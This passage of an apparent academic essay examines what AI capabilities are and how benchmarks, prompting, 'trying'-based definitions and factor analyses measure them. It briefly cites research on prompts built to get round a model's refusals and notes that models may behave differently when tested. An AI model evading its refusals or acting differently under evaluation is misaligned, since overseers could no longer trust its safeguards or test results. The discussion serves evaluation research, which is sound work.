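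The standard may be too demanding for AI, where people often care more about which model is better than about the exact figures. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers collected new photographs using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. So a claim that one model classifies images better than another may hold for new photographs even if the models' error rates change. But Hardy and colleagues found that on some agent benchmarks, the ranking depended heavily on the scaffold.

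A more basic problem for the strict version is that it makes every test valid. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement completely defines a concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is any good. A team could use a spelling quiz as its test of mathematical capability, and nobody could object that the quiz measured the wrong thing. Few people have been willing to defend this. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in chapter 28 of *Cumulative Record* that Bridgman's formula "cannot be taken literally", and Bridgman himself later admitted that it went too far when taken out of context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later psychologists treated operational definitions as provisional tools for stating what they would count as evidence of something, which is close to the modest version.

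### Why a system fails

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, to tea whose temperature is given as 62.5% after eight indicators are dipped in it. The model's score doesn't show whether it fails on large numbers, on long chains of reasoning or on something else. And because nobody has calibrated the indicators, the result can't be used to draw conclusions about tea hotter than any they have tested.

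A defender can reply that it was fine to report that five of the eight indicators reacted, and that the mistake was to call this result a temperature. The report even supports a prediction, since another cup of the same tea would probably set off the same five indicators. Voudouris and colleagues accept that summaries of performance are useful for narrow engineering purposes.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Suppose that two models both score 62.5%, but one fails at geometry and the other at long calculations. A firm that needs help with geometry would be badly misled if it treated them as equally capable. The tester can give a separate score for each branch of mathematics, and those scores would still be summaries. But there are countless ways to divide up 12,500 problems, such as by topic, by length or by the first letter of the question. To choose a useful one, the tester needs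 some idea of what makes problems hard.

### Which variation is noise

Jo and Wilson press a related point about averaging itself. They argue that an evaluation should start from a stated theory of capability, because even a plain average assumes one. In classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people, the result on question i is

φ_i = θ_i + ε_i,

where θ_i is the true score on that question and ε_i is random error. The errors average out to zero, so the mean result over many questions estimates the capability. Jo and Wilson object that much of the variation in AI scores isn't random. Changes of wording, sampling settings or context shift the results systematically. For wording alone, the equation becomes

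φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i,

where s(x_i) is the effect of the particular wording x_i. A benchmark usually has one wording for each question, and the same people tend to write all of them, so these effects need not cancel out.

To see how much this matters, they gave seven small open models eight sets of questions, in the original wording and in 20 variants of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the variants by as much as 15 percentage points, in either direction. On questions about causation, two smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same families in the original wording, but lower when the variants were averaged. They also tested GPT-4.1 and its smaller version on two sets of questions, where the effects were generally smaller but still present.

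Averaging over wordings is also a choice. It fits the view that a model's capability is its typical performance across the ways people naturally phrase a question, though nobody knows exactly what those ways are. Someone who worries about misuse may care about the wording that works best, and would then treat the variation that Jo and Wilson average away as useful information.

The same answers can also lead to different diagnoses under different theories. Jo and Wilson analysed the results with a model in which each task requires certain skills, so poor film recommendations had to count against a system's social reasoning. When they used another model that also included knowledge of the world, many of the failures were attributed to a lack of knowledge, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly. They don't claim that either theory is correct.

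They consider the reply that benchmarks are rules of thumb for engineers, who need something quick and simple. They don't object to that use, but they think that even a rule of thumb makes assumptions about which differences matter, and that these cause trouble when people reuse the score to support other claims. A regulator who reads a developer's score probably needs a theory of capability, though the developer may not need one to compare two versions of a model every night.

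### From a benchmark to a capability

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a framework from educational testing called validity theory. On the version they adopt, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. If M is the measurement, A a set of assumptions and I the conclusion someone wants to draw, they write

M ∧ A → I,

which means that the measurement and the assumptions together imply the conclusion. The further the conclusion goes beyond the score, the more assumptions it needs. Applied to the invented score of 31, their scheme looks like this.

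| Conclusion | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The model would solve about 31% of new tasks from the same source | The test tasks did not influence the model; they are independent draws from one source; there are enough of them |
| It would do about as well on other suites of this kind | Performance holds up across related tasks and sources of data; results under one scoring rule are informative about results under others |
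| It would do about as well at this kind of work in general | The tasks capture what matters in the work and cover its variety; the scoring rule rewards doing it well |
| It has an underlying capability of a certain strength | All of the above; a credible theory says what the capability is and how it relates to others; the tasks sample the behaviour that the theory connects with it |

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and weaker ones may be enough for a weaker conclusion. The modest version of the descriptive view needs only the conditions in the first row for its safest predictions, but most published claims go beyond those predictions. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, nearly half of which targeted something with a contested definition or none. Such a benchmark can't meet the conditions in the last row, because there is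 no agreed account of the capability its tasks are meant to represent.

Freiesleben and Zezulka are cautious about whether anyone can meet these requirements yet. Psychologists have spent decades on theories of human cognition, but it remains unclear how language models work or whether people are a good comparison. Even with a suitable theory, a test may leave out part of the capability or depend on something irrelevant to it, such as skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

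### Whether the modest version assumes causes

The modest version lets us predict performance under similar conditions, but those predictions depend on what counts as similar. The team expects the same result next Tuesday but not with a different prompt, so it must hold the causal belief that the prompt affects the score and the day doesn't. Freiesleben and Zezulka write of the second row of the table that "robustness is a causal term", because it means that scores stay stable when something else changes.

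Even Bridgman relied on beliefs about what affects a measurement. He remarked that a full account of how to measure with a rod would fill a large treatise, and that physicists leave out most of the details because experience has taught them that these don't affect the result. He wondered whether someone measuring a moving streetcar should jump on from behind or be picked up from in front, and said that only experiment could tell. A protocol for testing a model also includes some details, such as the temperature setting, and leaves out others, such as the colour of the server. The tester has to know something about causes to decide which to include.

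Ryle had no objection to talk of causal connections as long as it meant only that we have established a law, and he thought that a dispositional statement entitles us to change things as well as to predict them. So the modest version can include claims about what would happen if someone altered the prompt. It needs a further assumption when the team credits the model in particular. If the team predicts that the model will keep its score in a new scaffold, it assumes that the model, and not the old scaffold, was supplying the answers. This assumption is the production claim, that something in the model helps to produce its successes.

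A defender of this view need not claim that a single property explains all 31 successes. Predictions about new tasks from the same source would be just as good if the successes came from 31 unrelated tricks. But the model might have no tricks for quite different tasks, so predictions about those require either evidence that success on the two kinds of task goes together or a reason to expect it. The modest version also doesn't require the capability to be a cause in addition to the weights. Like realism, it assumes that scores depend on the model and its circumstances in ways that testers can discover. Those circumstances include the test itself, since a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A protocol that doesn't control for this is a poor basis for predicting ordinary use.

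## The view that a capability is what a model would do if it tried

When we ask whether someone can swim, we usually want to know what would happen if they tried. A swimmer who stays on the beach all day can still swim, while someone carried ashore by a wave may not be able to. Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to AI. They hold that, roughly, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The difficulty is defining "tried" for a language model without assuming that the model has a will.

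Philosophers call this a conditional analysis of ability. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, trace it to David Hume and G. E. Moore, who took it up in 1912. Counterexamples were well known by the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin don't claim that the analysis fully accounts for human abilities, but they think it can still be useful for models.

### Success under some conditions

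Harding and Sharadin begin by rejecting the crudest test for a capability, which is whether the model answers one question correctly under one set of conditions. Their example is Kevin, who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin may guess right about a single vase, so an account of capabilities has to require reliable success. It also has to separate competence from performance, since Kevin doesn't lose his skill when the lighting is bad.

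On one simple definition, which meets both requirements, a model can do X if there are background conditions under which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin believe that most people in machine learning have something like this in mind. It fits how people in the field work, since they search for a good prompt and credit the model with the result.

The definition counts too many things as capabilities. Mandelkern and colleagues make a similar objection to theories on which people can do whatever is compatible with certain facts about them. Susie, a small child, hardly ever hits the dartboard. Nothing about her rules out a bullseye on the next throw, but we would hesitate to say she can hit one. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random, is an extreme case, at least if a lucky series of draws counts as a set of background conditions.

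Harding and Sharadin therefore add a third requirement, non-coincidence, under which accidental successes should not count as evidence of a capability. Suppose Kevin sorts a whole collection correctly. He may have memorised the labels of these vases, in which case he would fail with new ones. Or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones, which works only because the forgeries in this collection happen to be battered. He would then mistake a battered Ming for a forgery.

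Models succeed by coincidence too. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premise, explained much of this success. By that rule, "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer". When they wrote examples where these rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. Similarly, Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its answers to them were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

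Harding and Sharadin count a method as coincidental only if it would give a different result from the real skill in some possible case. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, we could fairly say that he could detect forgeries. They also allow for narrower abilities. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin already knows could reasonably employ him and say that he can detect forgeries in that job.

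Mandelkern, writing alone, describes a conflict between two natural thoughts, that success entails ability and that ability requires control. The first seems right because someone who has just done a thing evidently could do it. But a fluke is a success without control, so we can't keep both. Harding and Sharadin keep the second. They suggest that the first is appealing because "can" has a different sense, in which we mean only that something can happen.

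The past tense makes this confusion more likely. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis discuss the sentence "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night". On one prominent reading, it implies that Luc lifted the suitcase, and they argue that it also presupposes that he tried. Test reports often contain similar sentences, such as "The model was able to break into the network". This normally means that the model did so at least once, which is weaker evidence of a general capability than it may sound.

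### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin's own definition keeps the search for good conditions and adds a conditional. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across questions, the model succeeds at X whenever its output is "best explained by its being directed at" X. They call being directed at X "trying" for convenience, and say that their definition doesn't depend on whether that is the right word.

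A teleological explanation explains something by the end it is directed at, as when we say that Kevin picked up the vase in order to see the glaze. Harding and Sharadin judge such explanations by their predictions. If a model's answer is directed at adding two numbers, we should be able to predict how the answer would change if we altered the question. Their behavioural test therefore requires the output to change when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and to stay the same when the input changes in other ways.

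Their example is the sum of 23 and 34. A model that answers 57 seems to be adding. But it would also answer 57 if prompted to output 57 whatever the question, and it might do so if prompted to output a random number between 50 and 60. The test distinguishes these three cases.

| What the prompt asks for | Answer after changing 23 to 24 | Answer after writing "plus" for the + sign | Is the model trying to add? |
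|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of 23 and 34 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The number 57, whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No |
| A random number from 50 to 60, whatever the question | Varies at random | Varies at random | No |

Testers can check the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is repeating the number it was told to output, changing that number to 61 should change the answer to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" should make no difference. If a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, it should fail on new questions of the same kind. Harding and Sharadin point out that researchers already run experiments like these, and present their account as a reason to run them.

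The word "reliably" addresses a problem for simpler conditional analyses. *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* starts from a well-known puzzle in which rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts. You can block only one shaft, and you don't know which one they are in. If you tried to save them all, you would have to choose arbitrarily, so it is hard to say whether you would succeed. Most questions about what a language model would do are similarly hard to answer, because sampling is random. Harding and Sharadin can ask how often the model succeeds when it tries, which has an answer even when a single attempt could succeed or fail.

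### A protocol that counts only attempts

The definition leads to a testing procedure. Evaluators first decide what would count as doing X, choose a test for whether the model is trying, and write many questions. They run the questions under several sets of background conditions, discard every output that fails the test for trying, and calculate how often the model succeeded on the rest. If it succeeded reliably under at least one set of conditions, it can do X.

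For one set of conditions, if coincidental successes are left out, the ordinary score is

share of questions solved = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure measures the last factor. It could help explain why the invented model solved 12 of 100 tasks with a default prompt and 31 with a better one, since those scores fit two explanations. The model may have attempted 15 tasks with the default prompt and 40 with the better one, and succeeded on about four-fifths of its attempts both times, in which case the better prompt increased only the number of attempts. Or it may have attempted all 100 tasks under both prompts, in which case the better prompt improved its chances of success when it tried.

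Harding and Sharadin think that giving the model a few solved examples before the question may, among other things, get it to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. They also think that training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly reduces how often it tries.

Evaluators of safety training already use a notion of trying, usually without defining it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They counted a prompt as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful task, even if, for example, its instructions for an explosive would not work. They said that deciding what counted as a reasonable attempt might require human judgement. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the behavioural test could make this decision more principled, and perhaps automatic.

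### What happens to the failures

Excluding non-attempts could make a model look much better than it is. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but the behavioural test may also remove failures that count against the model.

Suppose a model gets half of all 12-digit additions right. A team gives it 200 of them and then rewords each question. When the model's original answer was right, it usually gives the same answer again, because there is only one right answer. When it lost track of a carry, it often makes a different mistake the next time. Say that 90 of the 100 right answers and 10 of the 100 wrong ones stay the same after the rewording, and that all of these answers change when the team alters a digit. The team doesn't count the other 100 outputs as attempts, because they changed when only the wording did. It therefore reports success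 on 90% of attempts, even though the model can do only half of the additions.

The discarded questions leave a wide range of possibilities. If the model attempts a share a of the questions and succeeds on a share r of its attempts, then the share on which it would succeed if it attempted every question lies between

ar and ar + (1 − a).

The model attempted half the questions (a = 0.5) and answered 90% of those correctly (r = 0.9), so its score if it tried them all would be between 45% and 95%. The lower figure assumes that it would fail all the questions it didn't attempt, and the upper figure assumes that it would get them all right. Reporting a along with r would at least warn the reader of this uncertainty. The team could also run each wording many times and compare the distributions of answers, so that it doesn't mistake random errors for a failure to try.

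Consistent mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose a model never carries, so it gives 52 as the sum of 27 and 35. If we change 35 to 36, it answers 53, and if we reword the question, it still answers 52. By the behavioural test, it is trying to add and failing, which seems right. But the definition relies on the best explanation of the output. "Adding without carrying" predicts all of this model's answers, while "adding" fails to predict many of them. So by the definition, the model seems to be succeeding at a different task, and the evaluators should discard its mistakes.

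Harding and Sharadin want to allow for failed attempts, and their account is of little use without them, because if every failure counts as not trying, a model counts as able to do anything. With people, we can usually appeal to what they meant to do. If a schoolchild forgets to carry and is annoyed when the teacher marks her answer wrong, we can tell that she was trying to add. To say that the model is trying to add, we need some reason to describe its task as addition other than the pattern of its answers.

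### Whether trying is a cause inside the model

One possible reason is the way the model came to behave as it does. Ruth Millikan explains a behaviour's purpose by its history. The heart is for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals to survive. If developers trained the model that never carries by rewarding correct sums, a theory of this kind might count its outputs as directed at addition. Donald Davidson instead explained actions by the beliefs and desires that cause them. On that approach, the answer would depend on whether something in the network plays a similar role. Scott Sehon thinks that explanations in terms of purpose don't reduce to causes, and judges them by how well they make sense of what the agent does in its actual situation and would do in similar ones.

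Harding and Sharadin don't choose between these views. They argue that we can check whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour without settling whether that explanation is ultimately causal. This is reasonable for the prompt that tells the model to output 57, since the result of changing the numbers could fit any of the theories. It is less satisfactory for the model that never carries, because the theories may imply different answers about what that model is trying to do.

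The account still makes causal assumptions even if it leaves the question open. When testers change 23 to 24 and the answer changes to 58, they have evidence that the numbers in the test question affect the output through the model. This supports the production claim, that something in the model helps to produce its successes, but it does not support either of the stronger causal claims.

The behavioural test also can't separate capabilities that lead to identical behaviour under all conditions, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. Their example is the difference between understanding a language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. A simpler example is a model that has memorised the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. It would pass every test of two-digit addition, and by their remark about Kevin and the Ming vases, we could fairly say that it can add such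 numbers. Testing it on three-digit sums would distinguish it from a model that has learned a general method. But if two models gave the same answers to every sum of any length, we couldn't determine from their behaviour whether they worked in the same way.

The test cannot be applied to some tasks. In translation, for example, nearly any change to the input might change the correct output, so testers may be unable to find an irrelevant change. Slightly rewording a benchmark question also may not show that the model hasn't memorised it. For these reasons, Harding and Sharadin treat the test as only one way of applying their definition, and say that evaluators may sometimes have to examine and alter the model's internal representations. They think that if trying turns out to be a state inside the model, whether the model tried will ultimately depend on what the network computes.

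### Comparing two models fairly

Harding and Sharadin argue that giving two models the same questions and prompt can be unfair, because the same conditions can hold back one model more than another. They imagine Elyna, who can detect forgeries as well as Kevin, but perhaps only while humming show tunes. A test that required silence would treat them identically but give the wrong result.

They recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best. Suppose that model A solves 60% of a set of tasks with one prompt and 40% with another, while model B solves 45% and 70%. Which model leads depends on the prompt, but if we compare their best results, B is ahead by 70% to 60%.

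Percy Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach in HELM, a large 2022 project for evaluating language models. They used the same prompting strategy for every model and avoided "model-specific incantations". They accepted that other prompts would give better results and might change the rankings, but regarded prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin answer that what a model can do is distinct from what its users can do with it. Both comparisons seem legitimate to me as long as nobody confuses them. A buyer who won't spend time on prompts may learn more from HELM's.

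A prompt could contain the answers to the tasks. Harding and Sharadin's conditional is meant to exclude such prompts, since a model that repeats answers from its prompt isn't trying to solve the tasks. But the conditional doesn't exclude a prompt that explains how to solve them. A model that follows the explanation is trying, so if it succeeds, it counts as having the capability, even if it could not have found the method without help.

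The rule also requires evaluators to find each model's best conditions, but their search time is limited. If B's developer tried 500 prompts and A's tried two, B's ten-point lead may reflect the extra searching. Harding and Sharadin call their rule a partial answer. In practice, applying the rule requires at least an equal search for each model and fresh tasks for the final comparison.

### A model that can never try

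Suppose developers train a model to refuse so well that it never attempts to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that this training removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. They aren't sure that this conditional has a definite truth value, given how little they mean by "trying", but they accept it for the sake of argument. The protocol doesn't help here, because a model that makes no attempts also has no failed attempts.

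Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this problem for human abilities in the 1960s. In a version of Lehrer's example, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy, but Larry has such a severe phobia of red candy that nothing could induce him to take a piece. He can't take one, yet he would succeed if he tried, because he would presumably try only if he didn't have the phobia. Similarly, a man in a coma can't take a walk, but he would succeed if he tried, because he would then be awake.

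Mandelkern and colleagues propose an amendment, on which an agent can do X if some action A is "practically available" to them and they would do X if they tried to do A. Taking a candy isn't available to Larry, so the amended definition correctly implies that he can't take one. A can also be different from X. If David tried to breathe normally for the next five minutes, he would concentrate on his breathing and disturb it. He can still breathe normally, because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper instead.

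This view depends heavily on which actions count as available. Mandelkern and colleagues say that an action is typically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal. They imagine Lizzie facing 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, but she doesn't know which one wins, so it isn't clearly true that she can win. A bystander who knows that the seventh button wins might still say that she can, because she only has to press it. Mandelkern and colleagues allow for both readings.

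It is hard to say what a language model could reasonably decide. Harding and Sharadin instead suggest that an action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This likelihood is measurable, at least in principle, and the proposal gives the expected answer about a perfect refuser. But with ordinary sampling, nearly every text has some tiny probability, so someone has to choose a threshold. The proposal also makes capability depend partly on propensity, which the idea of trying was supposed to prevent. This dependence causes difficulty only for models that resist every prompt, because a model that refuses plain requests but complies with a cleverer prompt still counts as having the ability.

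The amended definition may also be circular, because it explains what an agent can do in terms of what it can try to do, which seems to be much the same question. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that they want to clarify the notion of ability, not reduce it to something else. This may satisfy a student of language, but a tester needs a way to tell which actions are available. Restating the theory in terms of dispositions may not help either. Some philosophers say that an agent has an ability if it is disposed to succeed when it tries, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that this view inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

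Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Harding and Sharadin, but Voudouris and colleagues offer a rival account that does not rely on the notion of trying, since it separates a task's demands from the incentives. They accept that a system may be capable of producing a synthesis route for a harmful chemical but never reveal this under any conditions testers could ethically create. They would estimate the capability from the system's performance on harmless tasks with similar demands.

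This gives a different answer about a model that refuses every request for a dangerous synthesis but plans equally difficult harmless ones well. On the amended conditional analysis, the model lacks the ability to plan the dangerous ones. Voudouris and colleagues could say that it probably has that ability, provided that the two kinds of task make the same demands. Their answer seems more useful to someone deciding how carefully to guard the weights, because a thief might find a way to remove the refusals and could then use the model's skill in chemistry.

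## Whether factors extracted from benchmark scores are causes

A model's skill at dangerous chemistry would be easier to predict from its skill at harmless chemistry if one property of the model caused both. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which gives some reason to expect such properties. Researchers summarise these patterns with statistical methods from psychology, and often call the resulting numbers capabilities. A number that summarises scores well may or may not correspond to a common cause of those scores.

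### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The usual model of test scores, σ(a(θ − b)), comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which each answer depends on the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b. The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, sets the steepness a to one, so the probability of success is

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

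When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, exp(1) is about 2.72, so p is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. At two units above, p is 88%, and at one unit below, p is 27%.

Nobody observes θ or b directly, so a program estimates them by searching for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every θ and every b would not change them.

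The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI launched in 2025, applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness. At launch, Epoch set the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) claims that this method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks and track progress for longer than any single benchmark stays useful. Both claims could be true even if C were only a convenient summary of performance.

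Voudouris and colleagues don't accept such estimates as measurements of a disposition, because inferring difficulty from scores is circular and doesn't tell a tester how to write another equally hard task. Adding stronger systems or removing weak ones can also change the estimates, though a system's capability can't depend on which others were tested.

The second objection needs a qualification. If the Rasch model is correct, the relative difficulty of two tasks does not depend on which systems take them. When a system solves exactly one of tasks A and B, the odds that it solved A are exp(b_B − b_A), whatever the system's ability. Suppose that among 100 systems, 20 solve only A, an algebra problem, and 20 solve only B, a coding problem. The two tasks are then estimated to be equally difficult. Adding 100 systems fine-tuned on code, of which 5 solve only A and 45 solve only B, makes B's estimated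 difficulty lower than A's. Greater ability of a single kind could not produce this change, so it is evidence that the tasks depend on at least two different things.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) discusses what psychologists call measurement invariance, the general requirement that members of different groups with the same level of the underlying trait should have the same distribution of scores. A test may meet this requirement for English-speaking adults but not for language models, or for some language models but not others. The program will produce an estimate either way. The paper compares this to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number although the robot has no pulse.

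Voudouris and colleagues accept that item response theory can be used well, as in research on working memory. People in these studies have to remember a list while dealing with distracting items. Theory predicts that the task will be harder if the distractors are the list items in a different order than if they are in the same order. The predicted difficulty therefore comes from a hypothesis about memory that could turn out to be wrong. The linear logistic test model, an extension of item response theory, incorporates such hypotheses by calculating difficulty from features of the task, so it can also make predictions about tasks that nobody has attempted.

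### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between scores. Suppose that across many models, algebra and coding correlate at 0.72, algebra and translation at 0.63, and coding and translation at 0.56. A single hidden quantity, or factor, could account for all three figures if its correlations with the scores, called loadings, were 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for translation. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so algebra and coding correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each score is the factor multiplied by its loading, plus an error specific to that test. With only three tests, one factor can usually reproduce the correlations exactly, so a good fit isn't impressive unless there are many more tests than factors.

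In exploratory factor analysis, a program finds the loadings, and the researcher then tries to work out what the factors are. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which tests depend on which factors, then checks how well that structure fits the data.

The results for language models have not been very stable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two earlier studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. A year later, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a theory of human cognitive abilities to 591 models. The data didn't support the theory, and they settled on a structure with one factor that affected every test and accounted for about 66% of the variance. They called this factor artificial general ability.

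### Which way the arrows run

In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the scores, as a patient's temperature causes the readings on several thermometers. In a formative model, the scores make up the variable. Socioeconomic status is a standard example. A pay rise improves someone's status because income is part of status, but the status did not cause the pay rise. Leaving out income would change the definition of status, whereas throwing away one thermometer would not change the patient's temperature.

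A leaderboard average is formative, since whoever compiles it decides what goes in. Factor analysis uses the equations of a reflective model, but using them doesn't make the factor a cause. Researchers can test the equations, which imply that among AI models with the same level of the factor, scores on different benchmarks should be uncorrelated. If thermometer readings were still correlated after we had allowed for temperature, the thermometers would have to share something else, such as a manufacturing fault.

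Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that reflective models make sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the measurements. This would suit a realist about capabilities, but they also argued that a model of differences between people does not describe a process within any one person. To draw conclusions about individuals, researchers have to study how individuals work.

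The same applies to neural networks. Suppose 50 networks of different sizes each have separate circuits for algebra, coding and translation, and all three circuits work better in larger networks. One factor could account for nearly all the differences between these networks' scores. Yet no component in any of them would do all three tasks, and damaging the algebra circuit would leave translation intact. The factor doesn't vary within one network with fixed weights, so there is no correlation for it to explain.

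### Correlations without a common ability

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general intelligence was responsible. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without one. Suppose each model has 100 small skills, which vary independently from model to model, and each task uses a random 50 of them. Two tasks will then share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every task would closely reproduce these correlations. But if there are ten tasks, each skill has less than a one in a thousand chance of being used in all of them, so the tasks probably have no skill in common.

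Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities start out independent and then strengthen each other. For example, a larger vocabulary might help a child reason, and better reasoning might help the child learn words. The abilities become correlated even though they have no common cause.

Language models also differ in size and in the amount of training data. A model's size, measured by its number of weights, may be a common cause of success on many tasks. But size is not itself a capability, and it could work by improving many separate skills, as in the 50 imaginary networks.

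Benchmark scores can also correlate because models share ancestry. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If a base model happens to be good at both geography and logic, hundreds of its descendants may be too, and the resulting strong correlation between the two scores would come from one training run.

### Two studies of a leaderboard

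Two recent studies use the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for more than 4,000 open models. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. The average correlation between scores on two kinds of task was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size evidently explains some of the correlation but not all of it.

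An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns regards the factor as a stand-in for size and calls it illusory. The thesis instead proposes a "structured capabilities model", which includes size explicitly and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This model replaces the dominant factor with three main ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

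The comparison doesn't show that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have split up the dominant factor, with or without information about size. The number of factors can therefore depend a lot on the assumed shape of a curve, which is a little worrying for anyone who takes factors to be real.

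Kearns then tested how well the new factors predicted scores on a kind of task left out of the analysis. Their average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method that summarises scores without allowing for errors specific to each test. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 kinds of task. Kearns says the results do not justify causal claims.

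In the other study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed all six benchmarks on the leaderboard. They repeatedly sampled questions from each benchmark and compared six structures. Some had a separate factor for each benchmark, one had only a general factor, and others combined the two. They preferred a bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on a general factor and on a factor specific to its benchmark. This structure fitted the correlations between questions better than a general factor alone, and much better than six unrelated factors. But it was no better than the six unrelated factors at predicting answers held back from the analysis, so the case for the general factor depends on whether we want the structure to describe correlations or predict answers.

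Two of their checks count against a simple reflective reading. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, which suggests that a good fit is not strong evidence that a benchmark's questions share a cause. Under every structure they tried, some questions also remained correlated after accounting for the factors, so these questions, like the thermometers with the manufacturing fault, share something that the structure leaves out.

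The general factor had a stable relationship with model size, even after Hardy and colleagues allowed for who had submitted each model and how it had been trained. But most of the benchmark-specific factors had little relationship with size, and training seemed to move them in different directions. A chat template is a sign that developers have trained a model to follow instructions. Models with one scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following, but 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The MuSR estimate was much less stable than the other. If experiments confirmed both effects, no single ability could explain them, because it would have to rise and fall at the same time.

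They warn against interpreting their estimates causally and say that choosing the best-fitting structure "is not ontology". They add that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in studies of people, and that nobody has checked whether the same is true for language models.

### Scales fixed before the test

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") uses rubrics, rather than benchmark scores, to estimate how difficult a question is. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual a task is. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or above, with examples. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings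 that five people had agreed on.

The researchers then tested 15 language models. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating, and plotted success against the level of demand. The ability is the level at which the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B's ability on the scale for knowledge of natural science was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average from 62% to below 40%, but its estimated ability, like the 12-digit threshold for addition, would stay the same. The estimate also uses no other model's results, so it meets the objection that a capability should not depend on which other models were tested.

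The ratings helped predict which questions a model would answer correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to make this prediction from a question's ratings. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones.

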